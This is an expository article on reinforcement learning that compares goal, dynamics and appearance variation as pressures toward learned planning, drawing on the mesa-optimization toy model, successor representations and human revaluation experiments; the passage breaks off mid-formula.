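# Changing goals, dynamics or appearance during training: which kind of variation rewards learned planning

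## Three ways a training environment can vary, and why variation might reward search

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in an environment, and training strengthens whatever behaviour brought reward. If the environment never varies, one memorised routine can be enough, and agents trained that way often fail when a small detail changes. Designers therefore vary the training environment by moving the goal, rebuilding the world, or changing how its surfaces look. What is worth learning depends on which of these they vary. AI safety researchers are especially interested in one possible result, a network that learns to plan without being programmed to, working out where each option would lead as it chooses an action.

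### A maze with three exits

An agent starts at point S. The left corridor leads to room A and the right corridor to room B. Room A has two doors, the first to exit X and the second to exit Z. Room B has one door, to exit Y. Reaching X gives a reward of 1, and the other exits give no reward.

This maze illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. S, the rooms and the exits are *states*. "Left", "right" and "first door" are *actions*. The *transition function* $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Here every probability is 0 or 1, so $T(A \mid S, \text{left}) = 1$. The *reward function* $R$ gives the reward for each step. An *observation* is what reaches the agent's sensors, such as blue walls in A and green walls in B. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes, and an *episode* is one run from S to an exit.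 States, actions, transitions, rewards and a starting point make up a Markov decision process, called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. While X is the rewarded exit, that policy is "left, then first door".

In *goal variation*, the reward or target changes while the world's rules and layout stay fixed. If the reward moves from X to Y, every corridor still leads where it did before, but the best first move is right instead of left. If the reward then moves to Z, the best first move is left again, with a different door at the end.

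In *dynamics variation*, the effects of actions change. If the reward returns to X but the corridors are swapped, so that left leads to B and right to A, the agent's goal is the same exit as at the start, but it has to set off the other way. Examples of dynamics variation include a new maze layout, a slippery floor and a heavier robot arm.

In the last case, the corridors are restored and room A is painted yellow. The best action in every state is unchanged, so the route needs no revision. An agent whose rule was "first door when the walls are blue" will still fail, but only because it no longer recognises the room. This is *appearance variation*, in which only the observations change.

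*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes all three kinds of variation with one formalism, the contextual Markov decision process. A context $c$, which may be a random seed or a friction coefficient, is set at the start of each episode and stays fixed until the episode ends. The context can affect the reward function, the transition function, the starting state or the function that maps states to observations. In goal variation, only the reward depends on $c$. In dynamics variation the transitions depend on it, and in appearance variation only the observations do.

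Some papers divide variation differently. Kirk and colleagues count a new level layout as variation in the starting state. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, include both fixed layout and fixed appearance in the starting state. Moving a wall and repainting it therefore belong to the same category, and only a change in the sensor itself, such as a shifted camera, counts as a change of observation. This is valid because the state can always include the walls and their colour, but it obscures the difference that matters for planning, since of these two changes only moving the wall can alter the best route. Defining the state as just the agent's position in the maze restores the distinction. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a division closer to the one here, with "task generalisation"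 when only the reward varies and "dynamics generalisation" when only the transitions do.

Of the 55 benchmark environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 34 mix several kinds of variation. Ten vary only observations, one varies only dynamics, and none varies only reward. If an agent improves after training in one of the mixed environments, some kind of variation has helped it, but we can't tell which kind from that result.

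Wibowo and colleagues changed one component at a time in a 30 × 30 grid world. They trained three standard learning algorithms for 250 episodes, made the change, and continued training for another 150. The harm depended as much on the algorithm as on the change. DQN recovered better when the obstacles began to move than after any other change, but moving obstacles harmed PPO more than any other change did. The experiment provides limited evidence about planning for two reasons. The reward change altered the sizes of the rewards but left the target in place, so the agents never faced a moved goal. The agents also kept updating their weights throughout, so the experiment measured relearning.

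### Told and hidden goals, visible and hidden dynamics

Whether the agent is told about a change matters as much as the change itself. Suppose the reward is at exit X, Y or Z with equal probability and stays there for ten episodes. An agent that is told which exit has the reward can collect it in all ten episodes. An agent that is not told, and has no memory of earlier episodes, finds it in one episode out of three on average, whatever it does. If that agent could remember earlier episodes, it could try X, then Y, then Z, and keep returning to the exit where it found the reward. It would miss the reward in zero, one or two episodes with equal probability, so it would collect nine rewards on average.

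A *goal-conditioned policy* receives the goal as an input along with the observation. Hidden goals are studied in meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it gets good at picking up new ones. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) distinguishes the two settings by noting that in meta-reinforcement learning the agent never receives the task explicitly and has to explore to infer it. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a goal placed somewhere on a circle around the starting point. After training on many such goals, the agent finds a new one within a handful of episodes, where a standard algorithm starting from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of steps. Formally, they treat the identity of the task as a hidden part of the state. The agent's inputs therefore have to include its previous action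 and the reward that followed, since these are its only evidence about which task it is in.

*Fast adaptation* here means working out the current task or dynamics from recent experience without changing the network's weights. Beck and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any method that learns a task in a few episodes, even if it changes the weights. The maze agent with a memory adapts fast, but it does not have to plan, because it could have learned the rule "go back to the exit that gave a reward" during training.

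Changed dynamics can also be visible or hidden. If a plan of the corridors hangs on the wall at S, the agent can see a swap before it takes a step. If the two corridors look alike and the swap happens round the corner, the agent finds out by walking into the wrong room. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, explain why the hidden case is a different kind of problem. They argue that a fair test of generalization should admit one policy that is optimal in every training and test environment. Random textures satisfy this principle because they don't change the best action, but hidden changes in gravity or friction violate it. In many simulated robot tasks, the agent observes only the positions and velocities of the joints at one instant. These can be identical under weak and strong gravity while the best action differs, so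 no policy without memory can be optimal in both.

The remedy is either to add the value of gravity to the observation or to let the policy estimate gravity from its recent history. Irpan and Song's informal rule is that the policy must receive all the information it needs to predict the best action. The rule also applies to goals. Kirk and colleagues note that when the reward varies, the policy often needs some indication of the goal, or no single policy can solve the whole set.

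Any combination of the two distinctions is possible. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) assumes that the agent is told its task but has to infer what it needs to know about its environment from what it has seen and done so far. A household robot told to fetch a cup in a kitchen it has never entered is in roughly that position.

### Having a map and planning with it

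Take the fixed maze again, with told goals. The agent hears "Y" and goes right. What went on inside it?

The agent may have a stored list of moves: left for X, right for Y, left for Z. Or it may have a *world model*, stored knowledge that predicts the next state from the current state and action. To reach Y, it may have used this model to predict that left leads to A and then only to X or Z, while right leads to B and then Y, and so chosen right. Choosing an action at decision time by comparing the predicted consequences of alternatives is called *planning*. Other schemes fall in between, such as the successor representation, a table of how often the agent can expect to visit each future state under its current policy. All of these produce the same move, so behaviour alone will not tell them apart in a maze this small, with three goals.

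Finding a world model inside an agent also does not settle whether the agent plans. Zhu lists several uses for knowledge of the world. An agent can plan with it at run time, use it to generate simulated experience for training a policy, or hold it within a policy that acts directly. Only the first is planning in the sense above. An agent might be able to predict where each corridor leads and still choose its corridor from the stored list.

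*Invariance* is less demanding. It means giving the same response to observations that differ only in irrelevant ways. Handling the yellow paint requires only invariance.

*Learned planning* is planning that arises inside a trained network without its designers programming a planning procedure. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, looks ahead through a tree of moves because its designers programmed a tree search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied the terms in which much of the safety literature discusses learned planning. The paper defines an *optimizer* as a system that internally searches through candidates, which may be outputs, policies or plans, for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The training procedure is the *base optimizer*. If it produces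 a network that is itself an optimizer, the network is a *mesa-optimizer*. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself does none.

### A budget for search

Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model in which variety in the environment leads training to produce a network that searches. They measure optimization in bits. Each bit halves the number of remaining candidates, so singling out one policy from 1,024 takes ten bits.

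Suppose the environment comes in $N$ instances and each needs a completely distinct policy. Training has $P$ bits to spend, a quantity roughly proportional to the number of training steps. Some of them can go into tuning behaviour for particular instances, and those bits have to be shared out among all $N$. The rest can go into building a search procedure. A procedure that contributes $x$ bits of optimization at run time costs $f(x)$ bits of training, once, and the network can then direct all $x$ bits at whichever instance it happens to face. Each instance therefore receives

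$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x, \qquad \text{with } P - f(x) \ge 0.$$

The model assumes that training settles on the $x$ that maximizes this total. Setting the derivative to zero gives $f'(x) = N$, so training should keep strengthening the search until the next bit uses $N$ bits of budget. A bit of search helps every instance while a bit of tuning helps only one, so having more instances justifies using more of the budget for each extra bit of search.

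Hubinger and colleagues give no numbers, so as an illustration, let $P = 1000$ and $f(x) = x^2$, which climbs more steeply as the search gets stronger. The best $x$ is then $N/2$, up to a maximum of $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$, where $f(x)$ uses up all of $P$.

| Distinct policies needed, $N$ | Best $x$ | Bits per instance with search | Bits per instance without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1000.25 | 1000 |
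| 10 | 5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 50 | 25 | 32.5 | 20 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 10 |

At $N = 10$, for example, search uses 25 bits, the remaining 975 give each instance 97.5, and search adds 5. The total is 2.5 per cent higher than without search, a gain that a real training process could easily miss. At $N = 50$, search uses 625 bits, leaves 7.5 per instance for tuning and adds 25, so the total is 62.5 per cent higher than without it. Past about $N = 63$, search uses all 1,000 bits. The totals fall all the way down the table because variety makes the job harder for any network, but they fall more slowly with search.

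The $x^2$ term favors search because a weak search needs almost no bits. Elsewhere in the paper, Hubinger and colleagues warn that this may be wrong, since much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all, and gradient descent, which moves by small improvements, may never get there. To include that worry in the model, we can suppose that any search needs 400 bits in addition to the $x^2$. At $N = 10$ search now loses, 62.5 to 100. The two options break even at $N = 40$, and beyond that search wins, so variety rewards search only above a threshold. Neither the 400 nor the square is based on evidence, so the model can't be used to estimate a real threshold. Search at run time is also limited, because a network has only so much computation available when it acts.

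### What N counts

$N$ is the number of distinct policies that the environment requires, not the number of different-looking training episodes. If the maze appears in a thousand colour schemes, "left, then first door" is still the right answer in all of them, so $N$ is 1 and search is worth a quarter of a bit in a thousand. If $N$ were mistakenly set to 1,000, the formula would allocate everything to search. The network does need some training to recognise room A in new colours, but the model has no term for that training, and searching over routes would not reduce it.

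Moving the reward among three exits requires at most three policies, but rebuilding the maze can require many more. Ten doors that can each be locked or unlocked make 1,024 layouts, though many of these will share a best route. Goals can multiply in the same way if each goal is a list of exits to visit in order. So under this model, search is rewarded most by whichever kind of variation requires more policies that have little in common, whether it changes the layout or the goal.

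"Little in common" is imprecise. The policies for X and Z share their first move and differ only at the doors of room A, so one could count three policies here or two. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that their definition of $N$ is "somewhat vague", because one can divide an environment into instances at several levels. For example, they say it is unclear whether $N$ is larger for an environment with constant large-scale features and random small details or for one with two broad families of instances. They propose holding diversity fixed at every level except one and varying that. This allows comparisons within a single family of environments, but it does not provide a way to rank moved goals against moved walls, which is the comparison one would most like to make.

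A reader's comment on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the version of the argument that Hubinger and colleagues posted online, raises the same problem. Pre-training a language model on many tasks seems to work the opposite way from the toy model, because adding tasks makes it worth putting more into the shared training. The commenter tentatively suggests that the tasks do not need completely distinct policies, since GPT-2 handles many of them with the single policy of predicting text. That seems right, and it matters especially for goal variation, because routes to different exits of one fixed maze share much of their structure and the formula does not account for this.

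Hubinger and colleagues have a second argument for search, which doesn't depend on variety. Training tends to favour simple solutions. The list of turns through one long, complicated maze takes many bits to write down, while a general procedure for solving mazes may take few. A training process with a strong enough bias towards short descriptions could therefore produce a general maze solver from a single maze. Hubinger said again in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) that search generalizes well and is relatively simple. But in the maze example, the network receives the maze as input. A network that couldn't see the maze would have to store a map in its weights to search it, and a map generally takes more bits than one route through it. The bias towards simplicity also competes with any pressure for speed, which Hubinger and colleagues say should favour answers worked out in advance.

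### Would heuristics do?

Commenters debated whether search is necessary. One argued that with a large enough network and enough training, a bundle of learned heuristics could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks. This commenter expected AlphaZero's network to play very well with the tree search switched off, and pointed out that the systems that played Dota and StarCraft, video games where the program does not start with a perfect simulator of the rules, did not use AlphaZero's approach.

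The author who replied for the paper partly conceded the point. They believed that AlphaZero without its search played at about International Master level, which is strong but not superhuman, and said nobody knew how much search already happened inside the network. They saw the difference as one of degree, with heuristics doing pretty well in a diverse environment, added optimization doing better, and more optimization doing better still. The commenter did not accept this, because their claim was that heuristics are enough, whatever a hand-written search might add.

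Another participant proposed a game to settle it. Players take turns adding the letter A or B to a string, and after each turn a cryptographic hash function scrambles the result. After ten turns the first bit of the string decides the winner. Scrambling destroys any pattern that a heuristic could use, so trying out the continuations seems to be the only method that will work. The first commenter agreed and restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted having no definition of the word. From an empty string there are only 1,024 possible sequences of ten letters, few enough to memorise. The participant also suggested a one-player version that starts from a random string, and this variation makes memorising hopeless. Networks have since learned to plan in far less artificial puzzles, so the heuristics claim does not hold for all training, though it may still hold for most.

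A separate objection concerns the cost $f(x)$, which the model treats as independent of the environment on the grounds that optimization is the same general algorithm everywhere. The commenter called this blatantly false for any optimizer short of an idealised universal one, because practical search relies on the structure of the problem. For example, finding the longest path through a network of points is hard in general but easy if the network has no loops, and a good searcher needs that sort of knowledge built in. The author conceded that $f(x)$ varies, and the footnote now describes it as "relatively independent" of the environment. The author still suspected that environments differ mostly in how much optimization they need, and much less in how hard it is to obtain. The commenter had the opposite intuition, "quite strongly", and they left the disagreement unresolved, with no data on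 either side. If the commenter is right, adding new kinds of world raises both $N$ and $f(x)$, and the model no longer determines which effect is larger.

The same commenter also made a point that may be the most useful for comparing kinds of variation. Search generalizes only if the searcher can tell what its options are, what each will lead to, and how much the results are worth. The formula counts $x$ bits of search as $x$ bits of benefit in every instance, which assumes that the searcher always knows all three. It does know them when it is told the goal and can see the whole maze. But if the corridors are swapped out of its sight, an agent that plans flawlessly on its old map will go left for exit X and end up in room B.

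## What must be recomputed after each kind of change

How much the agent that went left for exit X and ended up in room B must correct depends on the form in which it stored what it knew. Suppose that exit X gives a reward of 10, exit Y gives 1 and exit Z gives 0, and that each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$. The exits are two steps from S, so at S going left for X is worth $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$, and going right for Y is worth 0.81.

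### Three ways to store the maze

An agent can store only these results, as a *cached action value* for each action: 8.1 for left, 0.81 for right, 9 for the first door in room A, and so on. It can then choose with a single comparison. It learns the values by temporal-difference learning, in which, after every step, it adds the reward to the discounted stored value of its next action and moves the value of the action it just took towards that sum. Psychologists and neuroscientists call this *model-free* learning because the agent stores no record of where an action leads.

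A one-step model has an entry for each action, such as "left at S leads to A", and a reward for each state. The agent chooses by chaining these entries together into a plan. The same researchers call this *model-based* choice.

The successor representation lies between the two. Suppose the agent's policy is "left, then first door". For the action "left at S", the agent stores the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted: 1 for S itself, 0.9 for A, 0.81 for X, and 0 for B, Y and Z. For "right at S", it stores 1 for S, 0.9 for B, 0.81 for Y, and 0 for the rest. It keeps the rewards in a separate list. To value an action, it multiplies each entry by the reward in that state and adds up the results, which gives 8.1 for left and 0.81 for right, as before.

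Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, set out the general form, which they take from Peter Dayan. Let $T$ hold the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step under the current policy, and let $R$ list the rewards. The values of the states are then

$$V = R + \gamma T R + \gamma^2 T^2 R + \dots = MR, \qquad M = I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma T)^{-1}.$$

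The inverse appears because $M = I + \gamma T M$. The expected visits from a state are the current visit plus the discounted visits expected from the next state. Once $M$ is stored, recomputing values after a change in $R$ is trivial, as *Reward Bases* points out. But the resulting values are those of the old policy, which matters a lot. Storing $M$ also takes 36 entries for six states and a million for a thousand states.

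### What each change spoils

In a *revaluation test*, the experimenter places the agent where a change happened, lets it look around only there, and then returns it to S. The test checks whether the agent's first choice at S changes immediately.

The first change swaps the rewards, so that X gives 1 and Y gives 10. The cached values at S are still 8.1 for left and 0.81 for right, so an agent that relies on them goes left. Even if it overwrites its old values completely at every step, its first run corrects only the value of the door in room A, from 9 to 0.9. The second run lowers the value of left to 0.81, which ties with the outdated value for right. An agent with a successor representation replaces two numbers in its list of rewards, gets 0.81 for left and 8.1 for right, and goes right on its first attempt.

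Now restore the rewards and rebuild the far side of the maze, so that A's first door opens onto Y and B's door onto X. An agent with a one-step model corrects two entries, repeats its calculation and goes right. An agent with a successor representation corrects its rows for the two doors when someone sets it down in A and B, but its row for "left at S" still contains 0.81 for X. It values left at 8.1, goes left and collects 1. To correct that row it has to walk the route from S. (An agent with one row per room that looked a single step ahead from S would get away with it here, because A and B are next to S. One more room in each corridor would catch it out.)

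Changing only the goal can make the successor representation fail too. If the original maze is restored and the reward of 10 moves from X to Z, the row for "left at S" still has a 0 for Z because the old policy never went there. The agent therefore values left at 0 and right at 0.81, and goes right, away from the reward. An agent using the cached values goes left, which happens to be correct, but then takes the first door and finds nothing.

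Finally, repainting the rooms requires the agent to update only its mapping from images to states. Appearance variation therefore gives no reason to prefer any of the three stores over the others.

| Change | True worth of left, right | Cached values | Successor representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1, 0.81 | 8.1, 0.81 | 8.1, 0.81 |
| X and Y swap rewards | 0.81, 8.1 | 8.1, 0.81 | 0.81, 8.1 |
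| A leads to Y, B leads to X | 0.81, 8.1 | 8.1, 0.81 | 8.1, 0.81 |
| Reward of 10 moves from X to Z | 8.1, 0.81 | 8.1, 0.81 | 0, 0.81 |
| New paint, rooms recognised | 8.1, 0.81 | 8.1, 0.81 | 8.1, 0.81 |

A corrected one-step model gives the true worth in every row.

The failure at Z came from a narrow policy, and wider exploration could prevent it. An agent that picked its doors at random would have 0.405 for both X and Z in its row for "left at S". With the reward at Z, it would value left at 4.05 and correctly go left. But random exploration causes a different error, because $M$ averages over what the agent used to do, while a planner takes the best option at each step. If the reward is 10 at X, 0 at Z and 6 at Y, the same agent values left at 4.05 and right at 4.86. It goes right, although going left and then through the first door is worth 8.1. Machine learning researchers reduce this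 problem by storing the results of several policies, using an extension called successor features.

Russek and colleagues tested two other fixes in simulated grid mazes. One agent learned one-step transition probabilities, $T$, and recomputed $M$ from them before each decision. It could find a way around a new barrier on its usual route, which the agent with a stored $M$ could not. It still failed when a larger reward appeared in a part of the maze that its policy avoided, because $T$ depends on the agent's policy as well as the maze. In the building example, the probability of going from A to Z depends on how often the agent takes the second door. If the agent never takes it, the probability is zero whatever the layout.

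The other agent stored its experiences and replayed them between decisions, each time updating its matrix as if it would go on to take the best action under the new rewards. After 10,000 replayed steps, it passed every test. With too little replay, it could handle only changed rewards. To choose an action, it only looked up stored numbers, so any planning it did happened during replay.

### People cope better with new rewards than with new connections

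Russek and colleagues tried many parameter settings, and none fixed these failures. So if people rely purely on cached values, they should ignore every distant change until they have experienced it from the starting state. If they plan with a one-step model, they should handle changed rewards and changed connections equally well. If they use a successor representation, they should handle changed rewards but miss changed connections.

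Momennejad and colleagues tried this on people in 2017, and Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen later re-created the experiment with a neural network in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024). Participants watched two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then saw only the later part of each sequence, with either the two rewards or the two final pictures swapped. Finally, they said which of the two opening pictures they now preferred. Either swap should reverse the preference. The analysis covered 58 people, who each played eight games with swapped rewards, eight with swapped final pictures and four with no change.

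People revised their preferences after swaps of either rewards or connections, but they revised them more after reward swaps (p < 0.01) and answered more slowly after connection swaps. No single strategy predicts this pattern. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people mix a successor representation with planning, and a model that added the two fitted the ratings well.

A second experiment gave evidence against the possibility that people plan after both kinds of change and simply find new connections harder to learn than new rewards. Participants chose their way through the rooms of a castle. One change, like moving the reward to Z, added a large reward that made a different door the best choice in a middle room. Only a reward had changed, so if the difficulty were just in learning new connections, people should have coped as well as with any other new reward. But the odds that they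 would switch their first choice were about half of those after an ordinary reward change, and did not differ significantly from the odds after a change in connections.

This makes it hard to attribute the pattern merely to difficulty learning connections, but it does not establish that people have a matrix like $M$ in their heads. Giallanza and colleagues reproduced the gap between rewards and connections with a network that stores individual episodes. Each episode contains a picture, its outcome and a context, which is a running blend of recent pictures. When a picture comes up again, the network retrieves the episodes that best match the picture and the context, and averages them. Since the context carries information about which pictures tend to follow which, the two explanations may be more similar than they appear.

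### When planning is worth the effort

If people mix strategies, the mixture might depend on how well the shortcut has been working. Kahn and Daw (2025), in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, tested this with 100 people in an online treasure game. From a home island, players sailed to one of two other islands and chose one of two boats there, each with a hidden chance of carrying treasure. After every voyage, a boat picked at random came to the home island and revealed whether it had treasure. Players learned about that boat without sailing to its island, so the visit could affect their next choice of island only if they used their knowledge of which boats were on which island.

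A planner values an island by its better boat, while a player with a successor representation values it by the boats they have been choosing there. Treasure found on a boat during a visit therefore matters to the planner mainly when the island's other boat has been disappointing, and to the successor-representation player mainly when they chose that boat last time. Kahn and Daw found both effects, which together accounted for almost all of the visits' influence.

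The rewards changed every 16 to 24 trials, and the shortcut worked after some changes but failed after others. Suppose the chances of treasure are 0.15 and 0.85 at the first island and 0.325 and 0.675 at the second. In a *congruent* change, the two better boats swap chances, and so do the two worse ones. The better boat at each island stays the same, so a player who values the islands by their usual boats compares 0.675 with 0.85 and correctly sails to the second. In one kind of *incongruent* change, each better boat swaps chances with the worse boat at the other island. The chances become 0.675 and 0.325 at the first island, and 0.85 and 0.15 at the second. The usual boats now offer 0.325 and 0.15, so a player using the shortcut sails to the first island, although the best boat is at the second. In the other kind of incongruent change, the two boats at each island swap chances.

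On a scale from 0 for pure planning to 1 for pure use of the successor representation, players averaged 0.604 after congruent changes and 0.336 after incongruent ones. The estimate was lower after incongruent changes for 93 of the 100 players. This count is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model pulls individual estimates towards the group average. When Kahn and Daw simulated players who ignored the type of change, they found no significant shift, so the design of the game alone did not produce the result.

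The islands and boats stayed in place throughout, so all these changes were goal variation. People planned more after the changes that made their usual choices wrong, as moving the reward to Z did in the maze. A theory of when goals make planning worthwhile therefore has to account for how the best intermediate choices change, which the number of goals predicts poorly. Kahn and Daw also fitted a model in which a single setting gradually shifts one calculation between the two strategies, and it gave the same pattern. Their result describes how people valued the islands but doesn't show whether the brain has two systems or one.

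Rewards can also drift continually instead of jumping. Simon and Daw (2011), in *Environmental statistics and the trade-off between model-based and TD learning in humans*, distinguished the speed at which the true rewards drift (*volatility*) from the random scatter around them (*noise*), both of which make learning harder. They considered an action that leads at random to one of two states whose rewards differ by $d$. A planner who knows the odds can track each reward separately and average them. A learner with cached values sees only a mixed stream of payouts, so the difference $d$ looks like extra noise. It therefore has to average over more payouts, including older ones that are out of date when volatility is high.

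With volatility $\sigma$ and noise $\varepsilon$, the smallest average squared errors that the two can achieve are

$$U_{\text{plan}} = \frac{\sigma\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 4\varepsilon^2} + \sigma^2}{2}, \qquad U_{\text{cache}} = \frac{\sigma\sqrt{\sigma^2 + d^2 + 4\varepsilon^2} + \sigma^2}{2}.$$

When $d = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the planner's error without noise is 0.010, and the error of the learner with cached values is 0.055, more than five times as large. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the errors are 0.055 and 0.076, so the planner loses most of its advantage. Planning should therefore help most when rewards change quickly and payouts contain little noise. If rewards change fast enough, though, both methods perform about as well as guessing.

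Simon and Daw then analysed 50 people who made 500 choices each on a rotating disc. Each action usually led to a particular next position, but on 30 per cent of trials the disc went somewhere else. After such a jump, a cached learner updates the action's value using whatever reward came next, whereas a planner uses the latest reward at the position where the action normally leads. Players relied less on the cached learner's reward in more volatile conditions, and less on the planner's reward in noisier ones. This matches the theory, but volatility favoured planning only in relative terms, because it weakened cached learning and left the planning effect roughly unchanged. The noise result is also fairly weak (p = 0.035), with 50 people spread over 12 combinations of volatility and noise.

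A changing world rewards planning only if planned choices earn more than others. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, found that they do not in the "two-step task", the task psychologists most often use to measure planning. A first choice leads with 70 per cent probability to one of two second stages, where the player picks between options whose chances of reward drift between 0.25 and 0.75. Simulated players ranging from pure habit to pure planning all earned about the same. People relied more on planning in a redesigned version where it did earn more. So a person who seems not to plan in the standard task may be saving effort without losing reward.

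Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, used a later variant of that task to test whether a history of variation makes people plan more. This is probably the closest of these experiments to training an agent. Their 140 participants chose between two spaceships, one that always flew to a red planet and one that always flew to a purple planet. There were two such pairs, so a person who had just found treasure on the red planet with one pair could use that knowledge with the other. For the first 125 trials, the pair changed from one trial to the next 80 per cent of the time for one group and 20 per cent of the time for the other. Both groups then played 125 trials in which the pair was equally likely to change or stay the same.

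In this shared test, the group used to switching had an average planning weight of 0.79 and the group used to repetition had 0.67, where 1 stands for pure planning. The difference is modest, and it comes from fitting a model to the choices. Held and colleagues had also predicted that the raw choices would show the two groups reacting differently to good and bad outcomes when the pair switched, but this pattern did not appear. The planning weight may also overstate how much participants planned. Someone who had learned to treat the two ships bound for the red planet as the same ship could keep one cached value for both and look like a planner. Held and colleagues propose brain imaging to find out whether people were generalizing between the pairs or looking ahead.

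### Old solutions for new goals

Even when people know a good deal about a task, they do not always work out a new plan from scratch when the goal changes. In *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025) had 38 people do a gem-collecting task in a brain scanner. Each of four cities held three kinds of gem, and every trial began with a list of gem prices. A price could be negative, so a city with many gems of that kind could lose money. The prices defined the goal, and the number of each gem in each city stayed the same within a block of trials.

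Under the four price lists used in training, the best choice was always one of the same two cities. The experimenters then mixed in four new lists, without feedback, under which one of the other two cities was always best. A person who worked out the profit for all four cities would have switched, but in 68.8 per cent of these choices people picked one of the two cities that had been best in training. When they did, they picked the more profitable of the two 93 per cent of the time. People seem to have calculated profits, but mostly for those two cities.

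Participants who considered only the two old favourites, and compared them correctly, would have given up only about 8 per cent of the possible profit, perhaps a reasonable loss for halving the work. The prices and gem counts imply that choosing the best city would have earned 180 per new trial on average, and choosing the better of the two old favourites 165. Participants actually earned 147, and random choice would have earned 77.

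Ignorance may also explain some of the reuse. People had chosen each of the unpopular cities in only about 6.5 per cent of training trials, roughly three times per block, so they may have had a poor idea of what was there. Planning with an incomplete model would produce some of the same choices. The brain scans do support reuse. During the new tasks, Hall-McMaster and colleagues detected activity patterns for the old solutions in visual and prefrontal areas, and people with stronger patterns in the visual areas reused the old solutions more.

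Storing goals and dynamics separately, as in a one-step model, also helps when both can vary, because the agent can keep its map when the reward moves and its goal when the controls change. Franklin and Frank (2020), in *Generalizing to generalize*, compare this to a musician who can play a familiar song on a new instrument. In their experiments, people steered a circle through a 6 × 6 grid to one of several labelled goals, using keys whose effects they had to discover. The circle's colour signalled the context, and several contexts shared the same key mapping, the same rewarded goal or both.

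When each key mapping always came with the same goal in training, people who recognised a mapping in a new context tended to expect the goal it had been paired with. They transferred mappings and goals separately when the mapping did not predict the goal. No single fixed strategy fitted all three experiments. So people can keep their knowledge of goals and dynamics separate, but whether they do depends on whether the two varied independently in training. A training set that always pairs one layout with one goal gives a learner little reason to separate them.

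### Passing the test without planning

If the first choice changes after the reward changes in these experiments, the learner is not relying on cached values alone. This does not establish planning, because a successor representation would produce the same change. Russek and colleagues observe that most of the evidence for model-based behaviour in animals and people came from tests of this type. The results of Simon and Daw and of Held and colleagues have the same limitation, because the connections in their tasks never changed.

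Changed connections are a harder test, and so are rewards in places that the old policy avoided. The simulated agent that replayed its experiences passed both, though it only looked up stored values at the moment of choice. Behaviour at S therefore cannot distinguish it from an agent that works out the route on the spot, unless the experimenter controls how much time each has had. Russek and colleagues suggest shortening the rest periods or filling them with a distracting task, which should make an agent that depends on replay choose worse. Time pressure at the moment of choice should do the same to one that searches through its options then. Momennejad and colleagues found that people answered more slowly after connections were swapped, which fits some calculation on the spot, though people also hesitate when they are unsure.

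Failing a test is also ambiguous, because the agent may plan well but with a wrong or incomplete map. Held and colleagues cite the criticism that much seemingly model-free behaviour in people arises this way. The agent may also be able to plan but have no reason to, as in the standard two-step task.

These tasks are also small. In Kahn and Daw's game, full planning requires only taking the larger of two numbers for each island and comparing the results. In the picture sequences, it requires following two links. A network trained on thousands of such games could learn a rule like "if the endings have swapped, switch" and pass without predicting anything step by step. Even the human participants improved over their 20 games. To make such rules useless, a task needs too many possible combinations of changes for any learner to have met more than a small fraction of them, and routes long enough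 that a few links don't determine the answer.

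## Why competence at many goals requires knowledge of the world

An agent can pass a revaluation test with a rule like "if the endings have swapped, switch" because the test involves so few goals. An agent that has to do well at many goals must store much more information about the world. Several theorems make this precise, and the strongest applies to any sufficiently competent agent, whatever its design or training.

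### What a single goal lets a model leave out

Suppose exit X, with a reward of 10, is the only exit worth reaching in the maze. If the agent's model wrongly predicts that room B's door leads to Z instead of Y, the error does no harm. Y and Z are both worth nothing, so the model still correctly values the door at 0, and the agent goes left as it should. If the reward moves to Y, the door is worth 9, but the faulty model still values it at 0, so the agent has no reason to go right.

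Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build a general definition on this idea. A planner typically starts with a guess $v$ at the value of every state and improves it by *Bellman updates*. Each update replaces the guess for a state with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state that the model predicts:

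$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S') \,\right],$$

where the policy $\pi$ picks the action $A$, and $S'$ is the next state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions $v$ if they give the same update for every combination of the two. A planner that needs only those policies and functions will get the same results from either model, even if one of them is wrong about much of the world.

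Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of adequate models. Grimm and colleagues show how fast it shrinks when the rewards are known. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the adequate transition models form a set of dimension at most

$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big),$$

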